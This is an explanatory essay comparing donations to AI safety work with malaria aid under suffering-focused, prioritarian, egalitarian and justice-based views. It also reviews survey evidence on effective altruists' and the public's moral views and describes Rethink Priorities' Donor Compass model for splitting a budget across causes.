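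Cures for disease are not pure benefits, so this part of the argument gives AI developers some defence, though a 10% risk of killing everyone is far greater than the risk from a slight increase in speed. The argument is a stronger objection to saving humanity so that trillions of happy lives can follow. If the future goes terribly wrong, the victims will probably not be the individuals who would have lived in a good future. They would suffer extremely, without having consented, for the sake of a chance that others would enjoy a pure benefit. Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of vast suffering, or at least don't increase it. Preventing great wars would qualify, as would some AI safety mechanisms.

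Much ordinary aid, such as Knutsson's example of sparing an older person chronic joint pain, creates little risk for anyone. Saving a life is less clear-cut because the survivor may harm others or have descendants who suffer. On this account, giving malaria nets is riskier than relieving pain. However, Knutsson treats involuntary deaths in an extinction like other involuntary deaths, so AI safety work still has value for the 8 billion people now alive.

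If the argument applies to everyone who makes future lives possible, it implausibly implies that parents do something seriously wrong, since every child faces some chance of terrible suffering and can't consent to being born. Imposing a harm also differs from enabling people to exist whom others may later harm. A donor who helps prevent extinction only makes future lives possible, while whoever tortures digital minds a thousand years later imposes the suffering. Knutsson's objection applies more strongly to developers, who would be building the systems that might cause that suffering.

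## What changes if the worst off and social justice come first?

An AI catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, while malaria nets go to some of the poorest families in the world. A donor might choose nets for that reason alone. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Others appeal to justice and think rich donors should address wrongs they share responsibility for before dangers that may never arrive.

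### Priority and equality

The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) starts with a number for how well each person's whole life goes. A utilitarian adds these numbers up. A prioritarian puts each one through a function g and adds up the results:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N).

Here w₁ is one person's lifetime well-being, w₂ is another's, and so on for all N people. The function g always rises, so any gain is an improvement, but it flattens, so gains to people who are already well off add less. If g is the square root, raising someone's well-being from 1 to 1.01 adds about 0.005 to the sum. Raising someone's from 100 to 100.01 adds about 0.0005, so the same benefit counts about ten times as much for the worse-off person.

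Poor people also tend to get more well-being out of the same money, a separate point that utilitarians accept. *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2023) cites research that found doubling a household's income raised life satisfaction by about 0.3 points, whatever the starting income. By that estimate, an extra dollar raises life satisfaction eight times as much for a household on $10,000 a year as for one on $80,000. A prioritarian counts this difference and also gives extra weight to the poorer household's gains.

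How much extra weight to give the worse off is an open question. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing between a suburb, which suits a healthy child, and a city, where a sick child can get treatment. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture made prioritarianism well known, put the children's well-being at 25 and 9 in the suburb and at 20 and 10 in the city. A utilitarian chooses the suburb, and so does a prioritarian who adds the square roots of these numbers, by 8 to about 7.6. To choose the city, a prioritarian has to give the worse off more weight than this, for example by counting a further benefit for a quarter as much when the person receiving it is twice as well off.

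Egalitarians, unlike prioritarians, compare people with one another. In an example from Larry Temkin, space travellers can steer a mineral-rich asteroid towards a planet whose people would benefit from it. Temkin thinks the travellers should sacrifice more to do this if everyone else in the universe is better off than these people, and less if everyone else is worse off. A prioritarian would have them sacrifice the same amount in both cases.

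Parfit also raised the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that made the better off as badly off as everyone else would be an improvement in one respect, even though it helped nobody. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would end all inequality. Egalitarians can reply that the loss would be vastly greater than the gain, but prioritarians don't think there would be any gain.

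### The reference case with extra weight for the worst off

A child who dies of malaria has had one of the shortest lives. Suppose that each child whom aid saves would otherwise die at four and instead lives to 64, and that lifetime well-being is the number of years lived. If each life's score is the square root of its well-being, saving the child raises the score from 2 to 8, a gain of 6. Suppose also that the ages of people now alive run evenly from 0 to 80, and that all of them would reach 80 if AI didn't kill them. On average, extinction would take 40 years from each person but lower their score by only about 3 points, because most people have already had a good part of their lives. Counting only people now alive, the lead of AI safety work over aid falls from a factor of about 2.7 to about 2.

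A logarithm gives the worst off still more priority, because every doubling of a person's years then counts the same. It cuts the lead to 1.4 to 1. These changes are smaller than the uncertainty about what safety work achieves, but they make the lead easier to overturn.

AI safety work protects the worst off too. In the reference case, it saves an expected 100,000 lives among the poorest billion people alone. Aid saves 200,000, so if all of those lives are among the poorest billion, a donor who cared about nobody else would rate aid only twice as highly.

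Giving priority to the worse off reduces the value of making rich people richer, but it weakens the case for the far future surprisingly little. If we valued each life at the square root of how good it is, a future life a hundred times as good as ours would count only ten times as much, but there might be 100 trillion such lives. For benefits of equal size, the same rule would erase a 50,000-to-1 lead for the far future over aid only if the future recipients were 2.5 billion times better off than the people aid helps.

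Helping the worst off outweighs benefits to any number of better-off people only if the worst off have absolute priority. Sufficientarians set a threshold for a good enough life and put gains below it ahead of any gains above it. If everyone in the future lived above the threshold, improving their lives could not outweigh helping one person below it today, however many future people benefited. But a long future would probably contain some people below the threshold, and an AI catastrophe would kill children who had not yet reached it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, doubt that any plausible egalitarian view gives the worst off absolute priority.

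The figures above weight what finally happens to each person, which philosophers call ex post prioritarianism. An ex ante prioritarian weights each person's prospects instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Anandi, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and must choose a treatment before she knows which:

| Treatment | Well-being if severe | Well-being if slight | Average | Average of square roots |
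|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

The ex post version recommends treating the severe impairment, even though the other treatment gives Anandi better prospects and nobody else is involved. The ex ante version recommends the other treatment. It also removes much of aid's advantage, because a four-year-old without a net will probably survive and so has much better prospects than a child who is certain to die. The four-year-old would still get some priority for being poor.

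Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for strong longtermism holds under ex post prioritarianism, much as it does under outcome risk aversion, because such views give extra weight to avoiding catastrophes. That seems right for AI disasters that would leave future people living badly. Among people now alive, however, prioritarian weighting favours aid, because children who die of malaria lose more of their lives than the average victim of extinction would.

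### People who might never exist

Adler (2009) says that how to treat future generations is straightforward when the same people will exist whatever we do, and harder when our choices affect who exists or how many people do. Parfit thought that prioritarianism doesn't apply when different people would exist in different outcomes, and that such cases need other principles. On his view, priority to the worst off gives no guidance about the 100 trillion future lives.

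Without the restriction, prioritarianism values creating people even more than the total view does. Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, points out that the first units of well-being in a new life count most. Creating someone with a life worth 10 is therefore better than giving 10 units to a person whose life is already good. In the reference case, if each future person has 80 good years, square-root weighting raises AI's lead over aid from about 67,000:1 to about 75,000:1.

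Adding up the square roots of people's well-being has the repellent consequence that a population can rank higher despite having far less well-being in total. For example, 101 billion people with lives worth 1 each score 101 billion, while 10 billion people with lives worth 100 each score only 100 billion, although the larger population has about a tenth as much total well-being. Many people already reject the total view because enough barely good lives can outweigh a flourishing population, but on the total view this happens only if the barely good lives add up to more well-being.

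Holtug nevertheless concludes that prioritarianism is the more plausible view, partly because it implies that adding a miserable life does more harm than adding an equally happy one does good. Square roots don't work for negative numbers, but g(w) = 1 − e^(−w) does, and it also flattens as w rises. A life worth 1 then adds 0.63, while a life worth −1 subtracts 1.72. A life worth 5 adds 0.99, while a life worth −5 subtracts 147. With that much priority for the worst off, a future in which 99% of people live at 5 and 1% at −5 is worse than no future, so a prioritarian could agree with suffering-focused writers that making survival more likely does harm.

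One proposed middle way is to give priority only among people who will exist either way and to count everyone else as the total view does. Holtug shows that this can rank outcomes inconsistently, so that B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but A is better than C. Brown's *Prioritarianism for variable populations* (2007) also rejects the simplest form of the priority view when populations vary and proposes revised versions. Nebel's *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People* sketches a person-affecting version.

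Another revision sets a critical level, and only lives above it add value. If the level is 25 years, an 80-year life adds √80 − √25, or about 3.9 instead of 8.9. Aid keeps its full value, because the children it saves already exist.

| What counts | AI safety work against aid | The same, with a tenfold smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Living people, no priority | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 3.8 |
| Living people, square roots | 2 to 1 | 1 to 5 |
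| Living people, logarithms | 1.4 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| Everyone, no priority | 67,000 to 1 | 6,700 to 1 |
| Everyone, square roots | 75,000 to 1 | 7,500 to 1 |
| Everyone, square roots, critical level of 25 years | 33,000 to 1 | 3,300 to 1 |

Whether possible people count therefore affects the ranking far more than how much priority the worst off receive.

### Would the worst off want superintelligence sooner?

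In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, the best delay before launching superintelligence is usually short, and giving extra weight to the worst off makes it shorter still. Badly off people lose less if the launch kills everyone and gain more if it succeeds, and those who are old or sick may not live to see a later, safer launch.

Under Bostrom's formula for when to stop waiting, the best launch date depends heavily on how long a person has left to live. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10% a year from a starting point of 50%. Someone with ten years left does best if the launch comes after four months, when the risk has fallen to about 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is about 13%. A compromise that gives more weight to the first person would set an earlier date.

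Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. The younger populations might seem to favour waiting, but he replies that they only narrow this gap.

The result also depends on who counts as badly off. If the worst off are the people whose whole lives will be shortest, Bostrom expects the weighting in rich countries to favour older people. People around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. But some people think that about 70 years makes a full life and that later years add little. On that view the young are worse off, because they might not reach 70, and they also have the most to lose from a failed launch, so the best launch date would be much later.

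Bostrom rejects this idea. He argues that further years seem worthless in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many very old people value living longer. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

A better reason to doubt the shorter timeline is that Bostrom weights people by how their lives would go without superintelligence, whereas ex post prioritarians weight them by how their lives actually turn out. On the ex post view, a child killed by a failed launch would be among the worst off. For example, a ten-year-old might live to 80 without a launch and expect another 1,400 years after a successful one. Counting years alone, launching now is better for the child than never launching if the risk of failure is below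 95%. Taking the square root of each lifespan, which gives more weight to shorter lives, lowers that limit to about 83%. The limit is still very high, but the weighting favours more caution.

Bostrom also assumes that a successful launch benefits everyone, and leaves aside the possibility that the country or company that builds superintelligence might gain far more than others. Poor people who received none of the new medicine or wealth would have faced the risk for nothing.

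### Whose injustices come first?

Prioritarians consider how badly off people are, and critics who appeal to justice also consider who is responsible. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that longtermists divert attention from present misery and fail to examine the economic arrangements that produce it. The main example is climate change, which is already killing and displacing people, mostly from groups that have long suffered injustice. Ord and MacAskill rank it below AI and engineered diseases because it is less likely to kill everyone. Crary thinks this reasoning is weak even on longtermists' own terms, because Ord accepts that environmental breakdown could cause political instability that leads to other disasters.

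Concern for the long run can conflict with giving priority to the worst off. Crary cites a 2013 thesis by Nick Beckstead, which argued that saving lives in rich countries is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor countries because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that those lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. A prioritarian can resist the original argument only by giving the worst off enough weight to outweigh the supposed effects on the future.

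Émile Torres, another critic, warns that stakes this large could seem to justify almost anything, including policies that cause millions of deaths in the near term. Crary agrees, and finds few safeguards in longtermists' reasoning. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* answers that the case for longtermism doesn't need tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, because the right policies could cut existential risk by 1% to 10%. That helps against the charge of fanaticism, but a large and likely benefit can also tempt people to do harm. Longtermists can better answer this worry by accepting a constraint on harming people.

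A subtler objection is that many harmless choices can add up to a harmful one. Justice Everywhere's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* describes an imaginary law that doesn't mention a minority but steadily directs resources to its neighbours, until after a decade the minority is far worse off. Similarly, no single grant for the far future takes anything away from the poor, but consistently favouring the future might seriously harm them. The objection is more convincing for governments, because poor people depend on their spending, than for a small philanthropic field. Aid still gets hundreds of times as much money as AI safety.

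The strongest form of the justice argument concerns debt. If donors' fortunes come partly from arrangements that keep other people poor, some of the money they give is repayment, and they can't settle the debt by funding a cause they think does more good. Rethink Priorities' example of Bill's broken window, in which greater need outweighs a debt, doesn't help longtermists here, because the people owed the money are also the people in need. The argument requires a connection between particular donors and particular wrongs. It is also a better argument for reparations or political reform than for malaria nets. Crary also attacks effective altruists' work on poverty, for measuring the benefits of single programmes and neglecting the movements that might change the underlying system.

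Schmidt and Barrett offer several replies:

- Some work on catastrophic risk prevents injustice soon. Pandemics do the most damage to disadvantaged people, for example, so preparing for them is partly a matter of justice.
- There may be a general duty to promote justice as well as duties to particular people. If you could press a button to end injustice in a distant country, you should surely press it, even if you had no part in causing it. Such a duty might extend to the far future, where most of the people whom injustice could harm will live.
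- Just institutions may also be better at handling long-term dangers, since those who profit from unjust ones tend to block improvements.

The second reply has a problem, as Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge. Extinction would completely fulfil a duty to prevent injustice, while a duty to create as much justice as possible would make larger populations better simply for being larger. Schmidt and Barrett also find it hard to see how failing to create future people could wrong those people. So duties of justice support making later lives decent much more clearly than they support preventing extinction for the sake of later generations.

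### Who chose these priorities?

Crary also objects to the power of rich donors, who decide which problems count and shape public life without answering to voters. She adds that tax exemptions for their charities cost the public money it could have spent otherwise. By the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund had committed large sums to longtermist organisations, some with close personal ties to the fund's advisers.

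This objection applies equally to a billionaire who pays for malaria nets, as Crary's comparison with other wealthy foundations shows. It is a reason to want more public control over philanthropy in general, but it gives donors little help in choosing a cause in the meantime. Mistakes about AI policy could affect people everywhere, though, so private influence there may need closer scrutiny than private spending on nets.

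Schmidt and Barrett think governments have a better claim than individuals to act for the long term, because governments have a larger effect and already have a duty to be impartial. But most theories of legitimacy require consent, a fair democratic procedure or reasons that citizens can accept, and voters don't generally share longtermist priorities. Reducing the risk of extinction may still meet these requirements, since extinction threatens the voters themselves. Schmidt and Barrett also cite a survey in which most lawyers and lay people wanted the law to protect future people more than it does. The fact that future people have no vote might also be a democratic argument for longtermism. But Schmidt and Barrett warn against treating long-term risk as a permanent emergency that lets governments override the public, because emergency powers could become permanent too.

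### AI as a source of inequality

A donor who puts justice first might still choose to work on AI, because AI could make societies much more unequal. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality grows without limit unless governments redistribute strongly or a shock such as war intervenes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that this was probably wrong about the past, because machines and workers needed each other. More hammers make each worker more valuable, but hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them. Trammell thinks Piketty is probably right about the future, though, because if AI could do the workers' jobs, people who own capital could grow richer without paying wages to anyone else.

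Schmidt and Juijn argue that inequality could in turn make catastrophe more likely. Wealthy groups may capture political institutions and use them for short-term gain. Unequal societies also tend to have less trust, which makes it harder to organise public goods such as pandemic protection. Political polarisation in the US House of Representatives has tracked income inequality, with correlations of up to 0.95 over some periods, and polarisation can lead to conflict and arms races. Schmidt and Juijn admit that polarisation may instead cause inequality, or that something else may drive both. If a small elite controlled AI when it became powerful enough to lock in society's values, the damage from inequality could last.

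One objection is that rich donors pay for much of the existing work on these risks. Schmidt and Juijn reply that moderate cuts in income inequality would leave plenty of wealthy donors, and that an elite's interest in its own investments is unlikely to match the interests of people in the far future.

They call all this speculative, and it covers only inequality within rich countries. They don't claim that reducing inequality is the most effective way to protect the future, so their argument gives a longtermist little reason to move money from AI safety to, say, tax reform. It gives someone who cares about justice a clearer reason to care about AI, especially about who controls it and who shares in its profits. These concerns overlap with Forethought's proposals against AI-assisted coups, but only partly with technical safety research, because an AI that reliably obeyed its owners would be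 less likely to kill everyone but could also make those owners richer and harder to remove from power.

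## Do people's moral views predict how they rank AI risk?

People who care most about the far future tend to rank AI risk higher, but moral views explain only part of the disagreement. The link is weaker than in theoretical rankings, where changing one moral assumption can move AI risk from the top to well below malaria nets. Some people may also have adopted their moral view because of a cause they already supported.

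### Rankings inside the effective altruism movement

Most of the evidence comes from the effective altruism movement, which has surveyed its members' priorities since 2015. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey, which drew about 1,850 responses. About 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty, but AI risk was slightly more often a respondent's single top cause. When respondents divided the movement's resources, they gave an average of 36.6% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to helping animals in the near term.

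The survey also asked whether people agreed with some of the movement's characteristic ideas. Four of these were associated with rating AI risk higher and global health lower: longtermism, risk neutrality, comfort with long shots, and the belief that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds. The associations were moderate, so plenty of people who accept these ideas still put global health first.

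The 2022 survey had asked about 3,000 people the same questions. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, give the levels of agreement.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| I'm comfortable supporting unlikely but high-impact projects | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I'm roughly risk-neutral, even if I may well have no impact | 37% | 41% |
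| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds | 27% | 43% |
| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

The first four answers tended to go together, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.47. Even for the most strongly correlated pair, one answer accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. As in 2024, people who accepted these ideas rated AI risk higher and global poverty lower. Average agreement hardly changed between the two surveys.

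But the same ideas were only weakly related to how people rated work on pandemics and nuclear war, which also protects future generations. One explanation is that people who care only about the living also want to stop pandemics, so they support that work whatever they think about the future. Another is that the four ideas partly reflect a preference for unconventional conclusions. In 2024, people who wanted to defer to mainstream experts rated AI risk lower, and deference is a view about how to treat evidence rather than a moral view.

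The statements also leave out most of the moral disputes that affect the ranking. They don't cover whether it is good to create happy people, how much happiness makes up for suffering, or whether small benefits to many can outweigh a large benefit to one. The statement about risk neutrality concerns one's own impact, so it doesn't measure aversion to the worst outcomes for the world. The statement about the long-term future combines a moral claim with a factual one, so someone may reject it only because they doubt that anyone can influence the far future.

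A high rating for AI also doesn't have to depend on concern for future generations. In the reference case, AI safety work saves four times as many living people as aid does. People who rated AI risk highly in 2024 gave a much larger share of resources to longtermist causes, but the survey's wording included global catastrophic risks in that category, so someone who only wanted to protect people alive today could have chosen it too.

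### Which comes first, the idea or the ranking?

Self-reported engagement with the movement was by far the strongest predictor of people's priorities, and more engaged people also tended to agree more with all four ideas. In 2024, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term human one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%.

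Members may come to care about AI by spending time with people who already do. In the movement's 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 57% of those who had changed their preferred cause had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. These changes are consistent with persuasion, but they don't show whether members were persuaded by the arguments or by the people around them.

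Selection could produce the same pattern if people who already worry about AI find more to do in the movement and people who don't worry about it leave. In a follow-up to the 2022 survey, with about 600 respondents, most said the movement's ideas had attracted them more than its causes. Yet almost a third thought they would probably not have joined if it had neglected the causes they cared about. How people rank AI risk may also shape their moral views, because someone who has taken a job in AI safety has a motive to find longtermism convincing. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, and its respondents are volunteers from a movement they chose to join.

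The wording of the question can matter too. About 250 people who worked actively on the movement's causes answered a separate questionnaire that asked how promising each cause was instead of how high a priority it should be. They rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk, although they had predicted that other members would do the opposite. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus.

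About 125 alignment researchers answered a parallel questionnaire. On average they valued liberty more and compassion less than the first group did. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Of all the values and personality traits in the questionnaire, the weight they gave to liberty best predicted their answer. Here a moral value does help predict an opinion about AI policy, but not about whether AI matters more than poverty.

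### How bad does the public think extinction is?

Most people have never chosen between these causes, but psychologists have tested some of the moral judgments behind the choice. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed about 2,500 people, drawn from the British public, the American public and Oxford students. Their main test, adapted from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

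Someone who thinks only about the victims will say the deaths of the first 80% make the greater difference, because there are four times as many. Someone who thinks mainly about the generations that would never exist will say the deaths of the last 20% make the greater difference, and so will find extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of several versions of the question. One replaced people with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. A fourth described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

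| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, most people judge extinction much as someone with a strict person-affecting view would, and on that view AI safety work ranks only slightly ahead of aid.

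Schubert and colleagues think many participants overlooked the long-term consequences rather than dismissing them as unimportant. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which the researchers take as a hint that careful thought favours that answer. The reminder is weak evidence that it does, because it mentioned only one consideration. A prompt saying that a long future might contain great suffering might have moved people the other way. The follow-up question also left out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including people who might prefer extinction to a catastrophe with survivors. That excluded 17% of the British group that saw no prompt and 34% of the equivalent group of students.

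People who had named existential risk as their most important cause answered very differently, and 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. This is the clearest match between a moral judgment and a ranking of causes in any of these studies. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers recruited it through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and online groups devoted to existential risk.

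A smaller study in the same paper surveyed 183 Americans. Those who thought the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence tended to judge extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.22), but these judgments were more strongly correlated with how good people expected the future to be (0.51). The moral belief accounts for about 5% of the variation in the judgments, and the forecast for about 26%. People who want to protect the future may differ from others more in their optimism than in their population ethics.

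How bad people think extinction would be doesn't determine how much they would spend to prevent it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought prevention should come before everything else only if the chance were higher. On the total view, a 5% chance would be more than enough to put prevention first if money could reduce it.

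### Future people and extra people

The public seems much more willing to accept that future people matter as much as we do than that adding happy people makes the world better. In one survey, 403 college-educated Americans read two short passages in favour of longtermism and then rated their agreement that people in the distant future matter as much as people today. The average was 5.79 on a scale from 1 to 7. But when they chose between a civilisation of ten billion people and an equally happy one of one billion, both lasting a million years, the average answer was 3.56, slightly in favour of the smaller one.

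Some people who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation mentioned crowding or scarce resources, although the question had ruled these out. That can't be the whole explanation, because 125 people were indifferent. The high agreement about future people is also easy to overrate, because the idea is pleasant to agree with. Support was much weaker, at 4.25, for a tax rise of five percentage points that would help only future generations.

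Many people may value humanity's survival for reasons that have little to do with how much happiness there will be. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman and colleagues report that people prefer a long, thinly populated human future, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more people alive at once. They interpret this as a wish for humanity to continue, beyond any concern for welfare. Someone with this wish would worry about extinction from AI without accepting the total view, but the surveys of effective altruists include no statement that would identify such people.

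### Do longtermists care less about people alive now?

Critics such as Crary say that concern for the far future draws attention away from present suffering. In *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young tested whether people with longtermist beliefs have less moral concern for the living. They asked participants recruited online about humanity's duty and power to help people who will live 1,000 to a million years from now. Anyone who scored at least 75 out of 100 for the nearest date, and as high or higher for the later ones, counted as a longtermist. In the first study, 154 of 693 people met these criteria.

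Participants then placed people, animals and other things in circles of moral concern, scored from 0 (outside the boundary) to 3 (the innermost circle).

| Whose moral standing | Longtermists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A person living in 100 years | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| A person living in 100,000 years | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| Present-day outsiders, such as people of other groups | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| Nature and animals today | 1.74 | 1.51 |

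Longtermists gave more weight to distant generations, as expected, and slightly more to outsiders alive today. They still gave future people less weight than present-day outsiders. The difference in concern for present-day outsiders was smaller and not statistically significant in a later study of 521 people (1.65 against 1.59 on average), but it reappeared in a replication with 1,166.

The results are good evidence against the idea that longtermists are indifferent to the living, but they don't answer Crary's complaint about resources. People can add someone to their inner circle of moral concern without removing anyone else, but a dollar spent on AI safety can't also buy a malaria net. Some of the pattern may also come from people who give high scores to almost any statement about caring. The longtermists in these studies were ordinary online participants, and probably few of them resembled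 the donors and philosophers Crary criticises.

### Attitudes to risk when lives are at stake

If most people thought it wrong to gamble with lives, that could explain a preference for aid over AI safety work. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, asked paid online participants to imagine a ship's captain who finds 50 people stranded in a storm. The captain can save 45 for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 45 either way. Participants said whether the captain must choose the sure rescue, must take the chance, or may do either. Others considered a similar choice about dispersing toxic gas, and some saw versions in which the gamble had only a 10% chance of success and the sure option saved five people.

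Caution was the least popular answer in both cases, though the differences among the three answers were small enough that they could be due to chance. Yeo found no sign that the answers depended on whether the chance of success was 90% or 10%. Answers were again split about evenly when the choice was between giving a single poisoned person nine more years for certain and giving them a 90% chance of ten. Pettigrew's argument for caution assumes that ordinary people are risk-averse on behalf of others, and these results are some evidence against that assumption.

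It is weaker evidence about AI. About half the participants failed an attention check, which left 201 usable answers in the main study. A 10% chance is also a thousand times larger than the 1 in 10,000 in the reference case, and Yeo warns that judgments could differ when the chances are tiny. The rescue also doesn't separate aversion to bad outcomes for the world from aversion to making no difference, the two attitudes that matter most in comparing AI with aid. All 50 people would die without the captain, so the number who survive is the number the captain saves, and people with either attitude would give the same answer.

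### Changing one belief at a time

Researchers would get better evidence than a correlation if they changed people's moral views in an experiment and then asked them to rank the causes again. Schubert and colleagues came close by randomly assigning participants to different prompts, but the participants judged how bad extinction would be and did not divide money between causes.

Factual beliefs are easier to change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after a lecture at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their agreement that the risk should be a global priority also rose. People can react this way without changing their moral views. But the study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and their average starting estimate was at least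 five times the median that AI researchers gave in the survey Jones cites. People can also call AI risk a global priority without ranking it above poverty.

A better test would measure moral and factual beliefs separately. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus proposes asking people to imagine a new world that is a utopia except for 100 inhabitants in extreme suffering, and to say how many happy inhabitants it would need before they would choose to create it. People who gave high numbers across, say, thirty such dilemmas would seem to have a stable view of how much happiness makes up for suffering.

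Researchers could then compare that ratio with the ratio of good to bad that each person expects in the future, as Althaus and Gloor's test for extinction risk requires. Two people who disagree about extinction may have the same moral ratio but different forecasts, or the same forecast but different moral ratios. Researchers can't tell which from a survey that records only their rankings.

Althaus expects the answers to depend on the wording and, for some people, to vary from one month to the next. Many participants would make up a number. Althaus still thinks it is often better to guess these ratios and reason from them than to guess the overall priority directly, because doing so introduces fewer biases.

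## How should someone unsure between these views divide resources?

Few people who have weighed these arguments feel certain that one view is right. A donor with one budget might put 20% credence (degree of belief) in the view that the far future matters most and 80% in a more sceptical view. Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund for such donors in May 2026. The fund pools their money and divides it among eight specialised funds covering global health, animal welfare, AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Its accompanying quiz, the Donor Compass, lets people apply the kind of model the fund uses to their own beliefs.

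### How the model scores a fund

In this model, a worldview is a bundle of moral weights, attitude to risk and factual beliefs that yields one ranking of causes. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* works through several, with data from 31 March 2026. The simplest one counts only humans, including those in the far future, and is neutral about risk. A year of life saved counts as 1, a year free of disability as 0.8 and a year of doubled income as 0.3. Effects in the next five years count in full, but the weight falls in steps to 0.5 for effects 100 to 500 years away and 0.1 for anything later. Each effect's score is

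moral weight × the sum, over all periods, of (size of the effect × weight of the period).

A fund's score is the total for all its effects. GiveWell's fund, for example, saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that and 65 in the following eighty. This adds about 12,900 to its score, and gains in health and income bring the total to 20,024.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work against pandemics and other biological threats, scores about 10³¹. Its work might prevent extinction, and in the model that is worth around 10³² years of life more than 500 years from now. The weight of 0.1 on those years hardly matters, because Sentinel Bio would still score over 500 times as much as GiveWell if the future held a trillion trillion times fewer years of life.

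Under this worldview, the model allocates all of a $10 million budget to Sentinel Bio. It allocates a $100 million budget in ten rounds, each time to the fund where the next dollar would do the most good. Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and a nuclear safety fund gets $40 million. The AI safety fund, run by the adviser Longview Philanthropy, gets nothing because it scores only about a tenth as much as Sentinel Bio. That gap comes from factual estimates, since extinction is equally bad under this worldview whatever causes it. Someone with the same values would put AI first if they thought money for AI safety achieved eleven times as much as the model assumes.

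### Why doubting the best outcomes reverses the ranking

A second worldview has the same moral weights but discounts the most optimistic outcomes. It gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile of a fund's possible results. An outcome at the 98th percentile gets about a fifth of full weight, one at the 99th gets 1%, and one above the 99.9th gets none.

The sceptical rule can make a project look harmful even when it saves lives on average. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of saving a million lives, a 1% chance of causing 900,000 deaths, and otherwise does nothing. On average it saves 1,000 lives. The rule removes nearly all of the possible gain and none of the possible loss, so the project looks about 9,000 lives worse than doing nothing.

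The table gives Rethink Priorities' scores, again with data from March 2026. The last column is the average for someone with 20% credence in the risk-neutral worldview and 80% in the sceptical one.

| Fund | Risk-neutral | Sceptical of the best outcomes | 20/80 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (pandemics) | 11.2 × 10³⁰ | −0.52 × 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ |
| Nuclear safety | 11.1 × 10³⁰ | −0.52 × 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ |
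| AI safety | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | −27.1 × 10³⁰ | −21.5 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | 19,842 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 | 17,333 |

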